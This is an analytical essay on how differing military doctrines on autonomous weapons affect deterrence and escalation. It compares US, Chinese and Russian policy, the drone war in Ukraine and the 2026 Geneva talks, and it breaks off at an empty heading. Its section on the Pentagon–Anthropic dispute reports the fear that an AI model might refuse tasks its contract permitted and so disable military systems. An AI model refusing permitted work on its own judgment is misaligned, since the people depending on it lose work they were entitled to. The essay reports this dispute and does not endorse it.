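# Deterrence and escalation between states that allow their weapons different degrees of autonomy

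## What autonomous weapons, deterrence and escalation mean

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have had a few such weapons for decades, mostly for narrow jobs such as shooting down missiles. A growing number of states are now trying to give machines a larger part in combat, but governments differ on how much autonomy to allow. One may require a person to approve each lethal attack, while its rival lets machines fire on their own within limits that commanders set beforehand.

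Deterrence is the effort to discourage an opponent from attacking, and escalation is the growth of a conflict in intensity or scope. Strategists developed many of the ideas about both during the Cold War, for forces in which people usually decided when to shoot. If two rivals of similar strength hand different shares of that decision to machines, it is unclear whether their threats become more or less believable, whether either has more reason to strike first, and whether a small clash between them is more likely to grow.

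### Who decides to fire

Weapons are usually classified by the human's place in a "loop", roughly the cycle of observing, deciding and acting that ends in a shot. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) takes three categories of human control from the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, no person can intervene in time.

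The words "in time" matter because some engagements are too fast for a person to intervene. US Navy ships carry the Phalanx, a close-range gun, as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds. Waiting for a crew member to approve the shot could mean losing the ship, so the crew can set the Phalanx to acquire and engage incoming missiles automatically. The gun therefore has a human in the loop on one setting and, at most, on the loop on another. A sailor with a stop switch can control an engagement that lasts a minute, but has almost no control over one that lasts four seconds. Leys concludes that once the loop moves too fast for human reactions, a supervisor becomes "at best irrelevant and at worst dangerous".

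The American CAPTOR is a clearer case of a human out of the loop. It is a torpedo in a capsule that waits underwater until it identifies the sonar signature of an enemy ship. People choose where to lay it and what it should listen for, but not which ship it attacks.

The US Department of Defense uses different terms. Its directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a system is "operator-supervised" if it is designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A "semi-autonomous" system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, semi-autonomous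 roughly matches a human in the loop, and operator-supervised is closest to a human on the loop. Even inside the Pentagon, "in the loop" is used loosely. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says the directive has always kept an operator "in the loop", although it covers weapons that need no operator after activation.

The phrase "specific groups of targets" creates a difficulty for anyone who wants a person to approve every attack. Under the directive, a particular flotilla is a specific group but a type of warship is not, so one approval can cover many ships. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. Nobody has settled whether the original approval still covers a search for each tank.

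### Why one weapon can hold several positions

The loop terms are better applied to a weapon's individual functions than to the weapon as a whole. The best argument for this comes from engineering. For *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, the committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, reviewed many studies that ranked machines by "levels of autonomy". It called the rankings counter-productive because they drew attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operator work together, and because they implied that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. The task force argued that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that designers or operators can assign each one differently to the human or the machine. The assignment may also change between phases of the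 mission.

The Board objected to the ranking of autonomy levels, which programme managers had turned into development plans. Leys extends the objection to definitions based on degree of control, including those that refer to a human's place in the loop. This seems fair, but the task force itself wrote that some functions may need "a human in the loop" while others do not, so it did not object to using the phrase to describe a single function.

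An uncrewed patrol vessel can hold all three positions at once. It may steer and avoid collisions with nobody watching, sort radar contacts into likely warships and likely freighters for an operator to check, wait for that operator's approval before it attacks a ship, and shoot at incoming missiles automatically under supervision. If its radio link fails and its software then permits it to attack ships without an operator, it switches from one of these positions to another mid-mission, with no visible change to the hull.

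The task force also held that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, because people supervise every system at some level and designers fix its limits. This helps correct the image of a machine acting on its own account, but in a crisis the pressing question is still whether a person will consider the specific target before each shot. The useful term is therefore *autonomy setting*, which means the degree of human control under which a weapon is operating at a given moment.

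A weapon can be operated with much less autonomy than its hardware allows. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop.

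### No crew, autonomy and artificial intelligence

Public discussion often confuses three properties that a weapon can have separately: having no crew, being autonomous, and using artificial intelligence (AI).

A weapon without a crew need not be autonomous, because a pilot in a distant building may steer it and fire its missiles. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) found that the vast majority of the US military's robotic and uncrewed systems were remotely operated. The proportion has probably shifted since then, but the distinction still matters when reading the news. Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on the Autonomous Warfare Command that the United States announced on 30 September 2026. That estimate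 does not show how many of the drones chose their own targets. A few drones in the war may have done so. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find and strike targets without a radio link.

Autonomy does not require an empty vehicle either. The Phalanx sits on a ship with a crew.

There is more disagreement about whether an autonomous weapon must use AI. The Department of Defense leaves AI out of its definition and sets further requirements for systems that use it, so a weapon can be autonomous without AI. The Israeli Harpy, which has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition. The Defense Science Board has used both a broad and a narrow definition of autonomy. In 2012 it counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as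 autonomous, and noted that engineers first applied the word to the spinning-ball regulator of a steam engine. In 2016 it called AI the main intellectual foundation of autonomy and set a stricter test, under which an autonomous system must be able to compose and choose among courses of action, while a system that follows fixed rules is only automated. The CAPTOR might well fail the stricter test, even though nobody reviews its decision before it releases the torpedo. The broad definition is therefore more useful for analyzing deterrence, although a weapon that composes its own course of action is harder to predict than one that matches a sound to a list.

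A weapon can also use AI while a person keeps the decision to fire. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while onboard software could correct the flight path after a lost signal and pick out targets within the group. Although the drones had no crew and used AI, they were still semi-autonomous under the American definition.

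### Two states and a strait

An invented case helps keep the arguments apart. Two states of similar strength both claim a strait and an islet in the middle of it. Each patrols the strait with armed uncrewed vessels and fewer crewed warships, and merchant ships pass through every day. The *approving state* has a human-approval rule, a doctrine that a person must approve each lethal attack in advance. Its uncrewed vessels can find and follow a target but then wait for an operator's approval. The *delegating state* lets its vessels fire on their own within set limits, for instance only at warships inside a marked zone during an alert.

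The two fleets carry the same missiles and radars, so any difference in how the crisis develops comes from doctrine. The rule covers lethal attacks, so the approving state can still set a gun like the Phalanx to shoot down missiles. Both states can change their vessels' settings through software.

Real doctrines are much less tidy, with exceptions for particular weapons and for emergencies. American policy, for example, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not human approval of every attack. Two real rivals would probably differ only in how much autonomy they allow, and each might depart from its own doctrine once shooting began.

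### Deterrence, credibility and crisis stability

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that the costs or risks of a course of action outweigh its benefits. This standard definition comes from Alexander George and Richard Smoke's *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy*, and *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) uses it as a starting point. Because deterrence depends on what the opponent believes, even a powerful weapon cannot deter an opponent who does not know about it.

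*Deterrence by denial* makes an attack likely to fail, as when the approving state fills the strait with vessels that could sink a landing force before it reached the islet. *Deterrence by punishment* threatens to harm the attacker in return, such as by blockading the delegating state's ports after a landing. *Credibility* is how strongly the target of a threat believes that the other side will carry it out. If the delegating state doubts that its rival would ever order the blockade, the threat has little credibility, no matter how many ships the rival has ready.

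Some made-up numbers show how these fit together. Suppose the delegating state values the islet at 10 units and gives a landing a 60 per cent chance of success, so the attempt is worth 6. The blockade would harm the state by 20 units whether or not the landing worked. If the state puts the chance of a blockade at 20 per cent, the expected harm is 4 and the landing looks worthwhile, but at 40 per cent the expected harm rises to 8, more than the attempt is worth. Denial can also deter the landing with no change in the threat's credibility. More defending vessels might cut the chance of success to 30 per cent, which makes the attempt worth 3 against an expected harm of 4. Leaders do not reason this neatly, and Sacks stresses that their biases lead them to misread each other's signals. Autonomy could still affect the calculation, because the delegating state must estimate whether the defending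 vessels will actually fire, and that may depend on whether a person has to approve it.

States have long used *tripwires* to raise credibility. A tripwire is a force or object whose crossing or destruction both sides expect to trigger a response. Sacks cites the US Army brigade sent to West Berlin in 1961. Anyone attacking the city would have had to fight American soldiers, which made it hard to believe that the United States would stay out.

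*Crisis stability* is "the degree to which mutual deterrence between dangerous adversaries can hold in a confrontation", a definition by RAND's Forrest Morgan that his colleague Burgess Laird uses in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). Under a narrower definition that is easier to apply, a crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first. The strait is stable in this sense if each fleet could take the first salvo and still hit back about as hard as if it had fired first. It is unstable if whoever shoots first would destroy most of the other's launchers, because then even a government that doesn't want war has a reason to attack first.

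### Three kinds of escalation

*Deliberate escalation* is a step that a state knows will raise the level of conflict, as when the delegating state sinks a patrol vessel to show that it will fight for the islet. *Inadvertent escalation* results from an intended act that the other side considers escalatory but the state committing it does not. For example, the approving state jams its rival's radio links as a mild warning, and the rival's commanders take the jamming for the start of an attack. *Accidental escalation* follows from an event that nobody intended, as when a faulty sensor on one of the delegating state's vessels registers a freighter as a warship and the vessel sinks it.

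These distinctions depend on the responsible state's intent, which the other side can only guess at. Autonomous weapons complicate them further, since a commander may deliberately switch a vessel to automatic fire without wanting the particular shot that follows. A reasonable way to sort such cases is by whether the weapon worked as its owners meant it to. The escalation is accidental if the weapon malfunctioned or fired outside its limits, and inadvertent if it did what its owners had set it to do but they misjudged how the other side would take it.

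### What kinds of evidence exist

No war or crisis between near-equal powers has yet been decided by a difference in how much autonomy each side gave its weapons. Reports of autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Libya concern individual weapons in wars already under way, and some are disputed. The Turkish manufacturer STM, for example, denies that its Kargu-2 drone acted autonomously in Libya. Even undisputed reports would be of little use for studying deterrence, because researchers cannot tell from a war in progress which attacks a weapon had prevented. Much of the research on existing systems is also secret.

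The remaining evidence is indirect. Strategic theorists use what people know about past crises to reason about what new weapons might do in one. Leys builds five such scenarios for the United States and an adversary, and Sacks works through a naval blockade. Wargames, in which players make decisions for states in an invented conflict, can show how things might go wrong but not how often they would. Survey experiments compare how different groups respond to slightly different versions of a crisis, but the respondents face no real losses. Accidents with existing weapons, such as the friendly-fire incidents involving the American Patriot missile-defence system in the Iraq War, are real events, but they did not involve a comparable rival. Official texts set out what a government permits in peacetime.

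Leys responds to the worry that analysts who do this kind of work mistake projections for data. He answers that defence planners have always had to predict from incomplete evidence, and that waiting until the weapons are mature would be riskier than making educated guesses now. That is a good reason to do the analysis, but its scenarios are still projections, and an argument about the strait is only as strong as its assumptions about how commanders, operators and software would behave there.

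## How far the doctrines of the United States, China and Russia differ

In the strait scenario, one state requires a person to approve each lethal attack and the other does not. The United States, China and Russia are the most likely real rivals to compare with that pair, but none of them has published such a requirement. Their official texts differ in what they require instead and how precisely they state it.

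The three governments have also published very different amounts about their doctrines. The American directive on autonomy in weapons runs to 24 pages and names the officials who must sign. China and Russia have set out their positions mainly in papers their diplomats wrote for the UN talks in Geneva, and neither has released an internal rule like the American one. One can still compare the three on four points: who must approve an attack, whether anyone can stop it, which targets and places are allowed, and who may grant exceptions.

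### American policy asks for judgment, not approval

The central phrase of American policy has stayed the same for over a decade. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and its replacement of the same name (2023) both require designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment well before the weapon fires. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously". It adds that the policy does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, though news reports often say it does.

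Suppose an American-style commander sends patrol vessels into a marked zone of the strait for six hours with orders to attack any enemy warship there. The commander has judged the zone, the duration and the type of target, and a reviewer could find that level of judgment appropriate. The same judgment would not satisfy the approving state's rule, because nobody has considered the particular ship.

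Neither edition explains what "appropriate" means. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 revision did not clarify the term, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity. The vagueness has some merit, because a gun that has seconds to stop a missile and a vessel that has an hour to study a freighter do not need the same amount of human attention. But it also lets two American administrations run very different forces under the same wording.

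The policy sets firmer requirements for stopping an attack than the phrase suggests. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off, and the department's principles for AI call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But only an "operator-supervised" weapon must let someone intervene, and the directive still permits an autonomous weapon without that supervision if it passes review.

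The directive does not list forbidden targets or places. It sorts weapons by whether they need a special review by senior officials, and weapons of the following kinds do not:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire at equipment and not at people;
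- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels is new in the 2023 edition. Under the 2012 text, an automatic defensive gun would have needed senior approval on an uncrewed patrol vessel but not on a crewed destroyer. The directive does not ban weapons that select people as targets, but they do not qualify for the exemptions for defensive weapons and must go through the review. The directive is the main American policy on autonomy, but it does not cover mines. That excludes the CAPTOR, which the US Navy classes as a mine and which is the clearest American example of a weapon with a human out of the loop.

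The review has two stages. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps engagements within limits of time and area, accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and makes failures unlikely and limits their effects. They also require plans for realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials check that tests, training and operating procedures have borne out the plans. The weapon must go through both stages again if its software, mission or intended targets change substantially.

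In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review at the request of any one of these officials. The 2012 edition did not allow a waiver to drop the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that restriction, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", which is fair for most of it. But a war with an equal power is the kind of emergency in which someone would ask for a waiver. The peacetime procedure is therefore a weak guide to what the United States would field a month into the fighting.

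The directive also leaves a gap that matters in the strait. The senior officials approve a weapon, including one with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but not which mode it uses on a given day. The directive does not specify who must agree before a commander switches modes once the weapon is in service. That depends on the weapon's approved use and on the rules of engagement, which governments rarely publish.

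### American policy in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June, President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not tell the Pentagon to drop or strengthen the requirement of human judgment. The deadline passed in early September. No replacement text appears to be public, and neither does any waiver, although the directive does not require the department to publish one.

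In April 2026 the US military approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which it has not released. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg reporters who read the doctrine found a chapter on the future that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It describes current practice as human in the loop, and says that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

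A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not select or strike targets autonomously. That may well be true of the newer AI products, but it can't be true of the whole arsenal, which includes the Phalanx, a ship-defense gun that can select and fire on targets autonomously. A doctrine under which machines would eventually initiate action also differs from what the official described, even if it is years from use.

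The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command was also still taking shape. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December on guidance from the leaders of the effort, Project Agincourt. A new command is evidence of priority and money, but it does not by itself show how much autonomy its weapons will have.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

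The most public argument over American practice was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic was negotiating a $200 million deal and wanted to keep safeguards against the use of its model in autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

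The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February 2026, and that Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label is meant to protect military systems from foreign sabotage, and the government had never publicly applied it to an American company under the statute in question. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal provisions.

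Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled against it on 27 August, calling it "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). In Washington, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but found that the Pentagon had reasonably feared the company would alter Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed, as Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not affect the rest of the government.

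The public record of the affair does not show that the United States was about to put Claude in charge of weapons. Anthropic argued that AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, while the government argued that a private company should not constrain military action and that refusals by the model could disable systems during operations. A government with a strict human-approval rule might have objected to a supplier's veto on the same grounds. The military was using Claude at the time, including to support the bombing campaign in Iran, but The Week's account does not show that Claude chose targets without human approval.

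The dispute does show that the Pentagon wanted to keep open an option that its published policy also leaves open, and was willing to lose a supplier over it. If the United States had a rule requiring human approval, Anthropic's condition on weapons would have made little difference to the department, because its own doctrine would already have forbidden the use. Trump's June memorandum then made independence from suppliers a general policy by requiring agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which American forces depend. Limits on autonomy in American weapons will have to come from the government itself. Some officers want such limits. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into lethal operations.

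### China's narrow definition of the unacceptable

China has supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons since 2018, but how much stricter this is than US policy depends on what the ban would cover. In a position paper for the Geneva talks in April 2018, China listed five characteristics of such weapons: they carry enough force to kill; they operate without human intervention or control throughout their task; nobody can terminate them once they have started; they kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets; and they evolve by learning from their surroundings, extending their abilities beyond what people expect. That same month, Chinese diplomats said they favoured a ban on the use of these weapons, not on their development.

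Hardly any commander would want a weapon with all five characteristics. A stop button removes the third, and a list of permitted targets removes the fourth. The paper is usually read as banning only weapons that have all five. On that reading, the delegating state's vessels would easily escape the ban, because they fire only at warships in a marked zone, they do not learn at sea, and headquarters can recall them by signal. A weapon that killed regardless of its target would already be illegal, because the laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

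China's working paper of July 2022 kept the five characteristics, but now used them to identify "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and added a class of "acceptable" ones. Acceptable weapons may have a high degree of autonomy but must always be under human control, which the paper defines as people being able to suspend them at any time and the weapons complying with the laws of war. This is arguably stricter than the American directive about stopping an attack, because the directive permits a weapon that nobody is supervising. It is looser about approval than it looks, because a person who can suspend an attack has not necessarily approved it. The paper doesn't limit where the weapons may be used or name an official who grants exceptions.

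Many weapons are neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's definitions. A torpedo that cannot receive signals underwater is not acceptable, because it cannot be suspended at any time. But if it can discriminate between ships and does not learn, it is not unacceptable either. The papers are consistent with a charitable reading, that they are a first draft and negotiators will fill the gap. They are also consistent with a less charitable one, that China would give up nothing it intends to build while other states accept a ban it sponsored.

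Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expect war to become "intelligentized", meaning that AI will shape command, sensing and weapons as computer networks did a generation earlier. The government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese-language sources for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, quotes an army academic who expects that human minds will eventually be unable to follow the battle and will have to leave most decisions to machines. It also cites a senior general, Liu Guozhi, who thought a hybrid of human and machine intelligence would be better than either alone. These statements were not orders, and military journals in every country print speculation. Foreign analysts also tend to translate the most striking passages.

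The Chinese Communist Party has political reasons both for and against letting weapons decide when to fire. The PLA serves the Party rather than the state, and political commissars and Party committees share command at every level so that no officer can use force against the Party's wishes. A leadership this anxious about control has reason to leave the decision to fire to people it can promote and punish. Yet the Party also doubts its officers' competence. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, describes in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019) how official media complain of the "five incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Leaders who believe this may think it safer to rely on software that carries out their instructions exactly than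 on such officers.

Which of the two prevails probably depends on the decision. The Party could consistently reserve the decision to start a war for itself and then let machines do much of the fighting, within limits set in Beijing. That would make China more like the delegating state than the approving one. But this is an inference from China's institutions, and there is little public evidence about what Chinese weapons are allowed to do on their own. The parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed aircraft and large uncrewed submarines, but it did not show how much autonomy they are given.

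### Russia's position and the practice in Ukraine

Russia has been the most consistent opponent of new rules. When the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, Russia voted against it, China abstained and the United States voted in favour. In papers for the Geneva talks, Russia has argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. It accepts that people must keep control, but regards direct control by an operator as only one way to do this. Others include making the system more reliable, limiting the types of targets and the time and area of operation, and letting an operator or a higher-level control system change the weapon's mode or shut it down.

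By this standard, the marked zone in the strait would be a form of human control. Russia's position is close to the American one in substance, since both allow a commander to set limits beforehand and leave the weapon to operate within them. But Russia has no public equivalent of the American review, in which named officials can refuse approval. Its definition of autonomous weapons covers uncrewed systems that carry out missions without any involvement of an operator, but unusually excludes "ordnance". A drone that destroys itself in the attack is arguably ordnance, so the kind of autonomous weapon that Russia has used most might not meet the definition.

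Jamming has pushed both armies in the war in Ukraine towards autonomy. A small attack drone steered by radio often loses its signal in the last few hundred metres, because jammers protect the target and the ground blocks the signal as the drone descends. With *terminal guidance*, the operator marks a target on the video screen, the onboard software locks on to its image, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way, even if it loses the radio link.

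Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimates in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. These figures come from the field rather than controlled tests, and developers have a commercial interest in them, but even half the improvement would explain the demand for it. Auterion, an American-German company, announced in July 2025 that it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine that year under a Pentagon contract. Bondar found that people still chose the targets. Under the American definition, a drone that homes in on a tank an operator has marked is semi-autonomous, and even the state that requires human approval for attacks could use it.

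Russia's V2U drone, which reportedly finds its own targets, seems to go further. Ukrainian military intelligence examined captured examples in 2025 and reported that the drone carries a small commercial computer and navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has a motive to alarm its allies. Wreckage can also show what the drone was capable of, but not what its operators permitted on that flight. More generally, Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often does not establish how far people were involved in individual attacks.

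The war in Ukraine also gives reason to doubt that autonomy is inevitable. Both armies now fly large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the operator. Jamming does not affect the fibre, so the operator can watch and steer until impact. The range is limited and the fibre can snag, but where it works, it gives an army most of the benefit of autonomous terminal guidance with more human control. Commanders in Ukraine appear to choose whichever weapons reach their targets, and doctrine has had little influence on the choice.

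### A drone that loses its link

The differences between the three positions are clearer in a single case. An operator sends a drone to search an area for air-defence launchers. After the drone arrives, jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone then finds a launcher that no person has seen. The question is whether it may attack.

Under the human-approval rule, the drone must hold fire and return, wait or crash, because the operator chose an area and a type of target but nobody approved this attack.

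The American answer depends on how the Pentagon approved the drone. If it approved the drone only as semi-autonomous, attacking the launcher would exceed that approval, because the Department of Defense does not count an area or a type of equipment as a selected target. The 2012 edition addressed this situation explicitly, requiring designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft did not select new targets by itself if it lost communications. The 2023 edition omits that requirement, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon effectively prohibits the same behavior by limiting the weapon to targets that an operator has selected.

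If the drone has passed the senior review as an autonomous weapon, it may go ahead with the attack, but only within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot finish within those limits, it must break off or consult an operator, and without a link it can only break off. Whether the same drone with the same software is allowed to fire therefore depends on review documents in Washington that the launcher's crew has never seen.

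China's papers do not clearly classify the drone. It falls outside the acceptable class because nobody can suspend it while the link is down. It does not fit the unacceptable class either, since it attacks only launchers and does not learn in flight. A designer could add a timer that ends the search after ten minutes and then argue that people had kept control by setting it. Whether the PLA would accept that argument is unknown, because its internal rules are not public.

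Russia's position allows a drone the most autonomy. Russia counts a limited area and a specified type of target among the forms of control it recognises, and it lets the state using the weapon choose among them. A state could therefore limit a drone only by area and target type, and the V2U reportedly behaves much like such a drone.

Most of the disagreement disappears if the operator marked a particular launcher on the screen before the jamming began, rather than only choosing an area to search. A person has then approved that attack, so American policy and the human-approval rule both allow the drone to finish it. China's demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time could still prohibit the attack, though applied that strictly it would also exclude many ordinary homing missiles.

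### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments had a chance to settle some of this at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it should be binding. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument.

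About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the conference ended on 21 November without them. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that experts were instead given a mandate to develop an instrument within two years and recommend its legal status. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, and any of the treaty's 128 parties can block a decision because it works by consensus. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had earlier forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

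Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Both descriptions are accurate, but the missed opportunity matters more for deterrence over the next few years, because until at least 2028 no treaty will specifically limit the three powers' autonomous weapons, and only the general laws of war will apply.

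The voting pattern also tests the approving state as a model. Most governments that want the strictest rules do not face a rival of equal strength with large uncrewed forces. Ukraine comes nearest to an exception. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists it among the states that supported or would have allowed a protocol that Russia worked to prevent. Yet Ukraine is also one of the heaviest users of terminal guidance. A state can start from a permissive position and still favour a legal limit, particularly if the limit would also bind its enemy.

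### Who looks more permissive

The written doctrines of the United States, China and Russia differ more in the procedures they require than in whether they permit autonomous attacks. All three accept in principle that a machine may complete some attacks without a person approving each one, and all claim that people stay responsible or in control. The United States has the most detailed safeguards and is also the most explicit that autonomous weapons are allowed. China has the most restrictive language about stopping a weapon, but it is part of a proposed ban that would cover almost no weapons. Russia's requirements are the least demanding of the three.

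The ranking is less certain for the weapons each state actually uses. The United States has used automatic defensive weapons at sea for decades and has openly organised to adopt more autonomous weapons. Russia has reportedly used at least one drone that searches for its own targets, and Ukraine has fielded partially autonomous weapons on a large scale. Outsiders could hardly tell whether China has gone the furthest or the least far. A rival trying to find out would learn little from the published texts.

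Each government can therefore plausibly argue that the other side is the one delegating decisions to machines. In his memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". A Chinese official could answer that the United States permits lethal autonomous weapons, expects AI to initiate attacks, is setting up a command for autonomous warfare and punished a company that asked for a limit. A Russian official could add the guidance kits that the Pentagon bought for Ukraine. An American planner could reply by citing Russia's V2U and the PLA's essays on machines that outpace the human mind.

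A state that requires human approval for every attack is best understood as a limiting case. The difference between real forces would vary from weapon to weapon and from hour to hour. For example, one side might require approval for attacks on crewed ships but not on drones, while the other might require approval only until the first shot is fired.

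## How each side judges how autonomous the other's weapons are

A navy that meets another state's vessel cannot tell from published doctrine whether that vessel will wait for an operator before it fires. It has to judge from other evidence, and its captains will act on that judgement even if it is wrong. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, holds that perception rather than reality drives how states behave. He expects people to think at first that a new technology works better than it does, and says that later, when it has improved, they may trust it less than it deserves.

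### Why an autonomy setting is hard to observe

Arms inspectors have usually counted or measured physical things. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Inspectors have nothing comparable to measure in AI systems. Kallenborn (2025) explains in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that autonomy is mainly software and may be "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise operate by remote control.

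Inspecting the software would not help for long. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject such inspections as much too intrusive, and notes that an owner who passed one could quickly upload a different version. In the strait, vessels on both sides may be capable of firing on their own, so a captain needs to know which setting the other side is using at that moment, which an earlier inspection would not show. An order from headquarters can change the setting for a whole fleet in seconds, whereas massing troops for an invasion takes days or weeks and shows up on satellite images.

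A rival that reads the setting correctly will still have some doubt about how the vessel will operate. An operator who approves every request within a second, without studying the picture, formally follows the human-approval rule, but the machine in effect chooses the targets. If the vessel relies on neural networks, even the owner may be unable to predict what it will do on the autonomous setting because, as Sacks notes, engineers have little insight into how these networks reach a decision.

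### What the clues can distinguish

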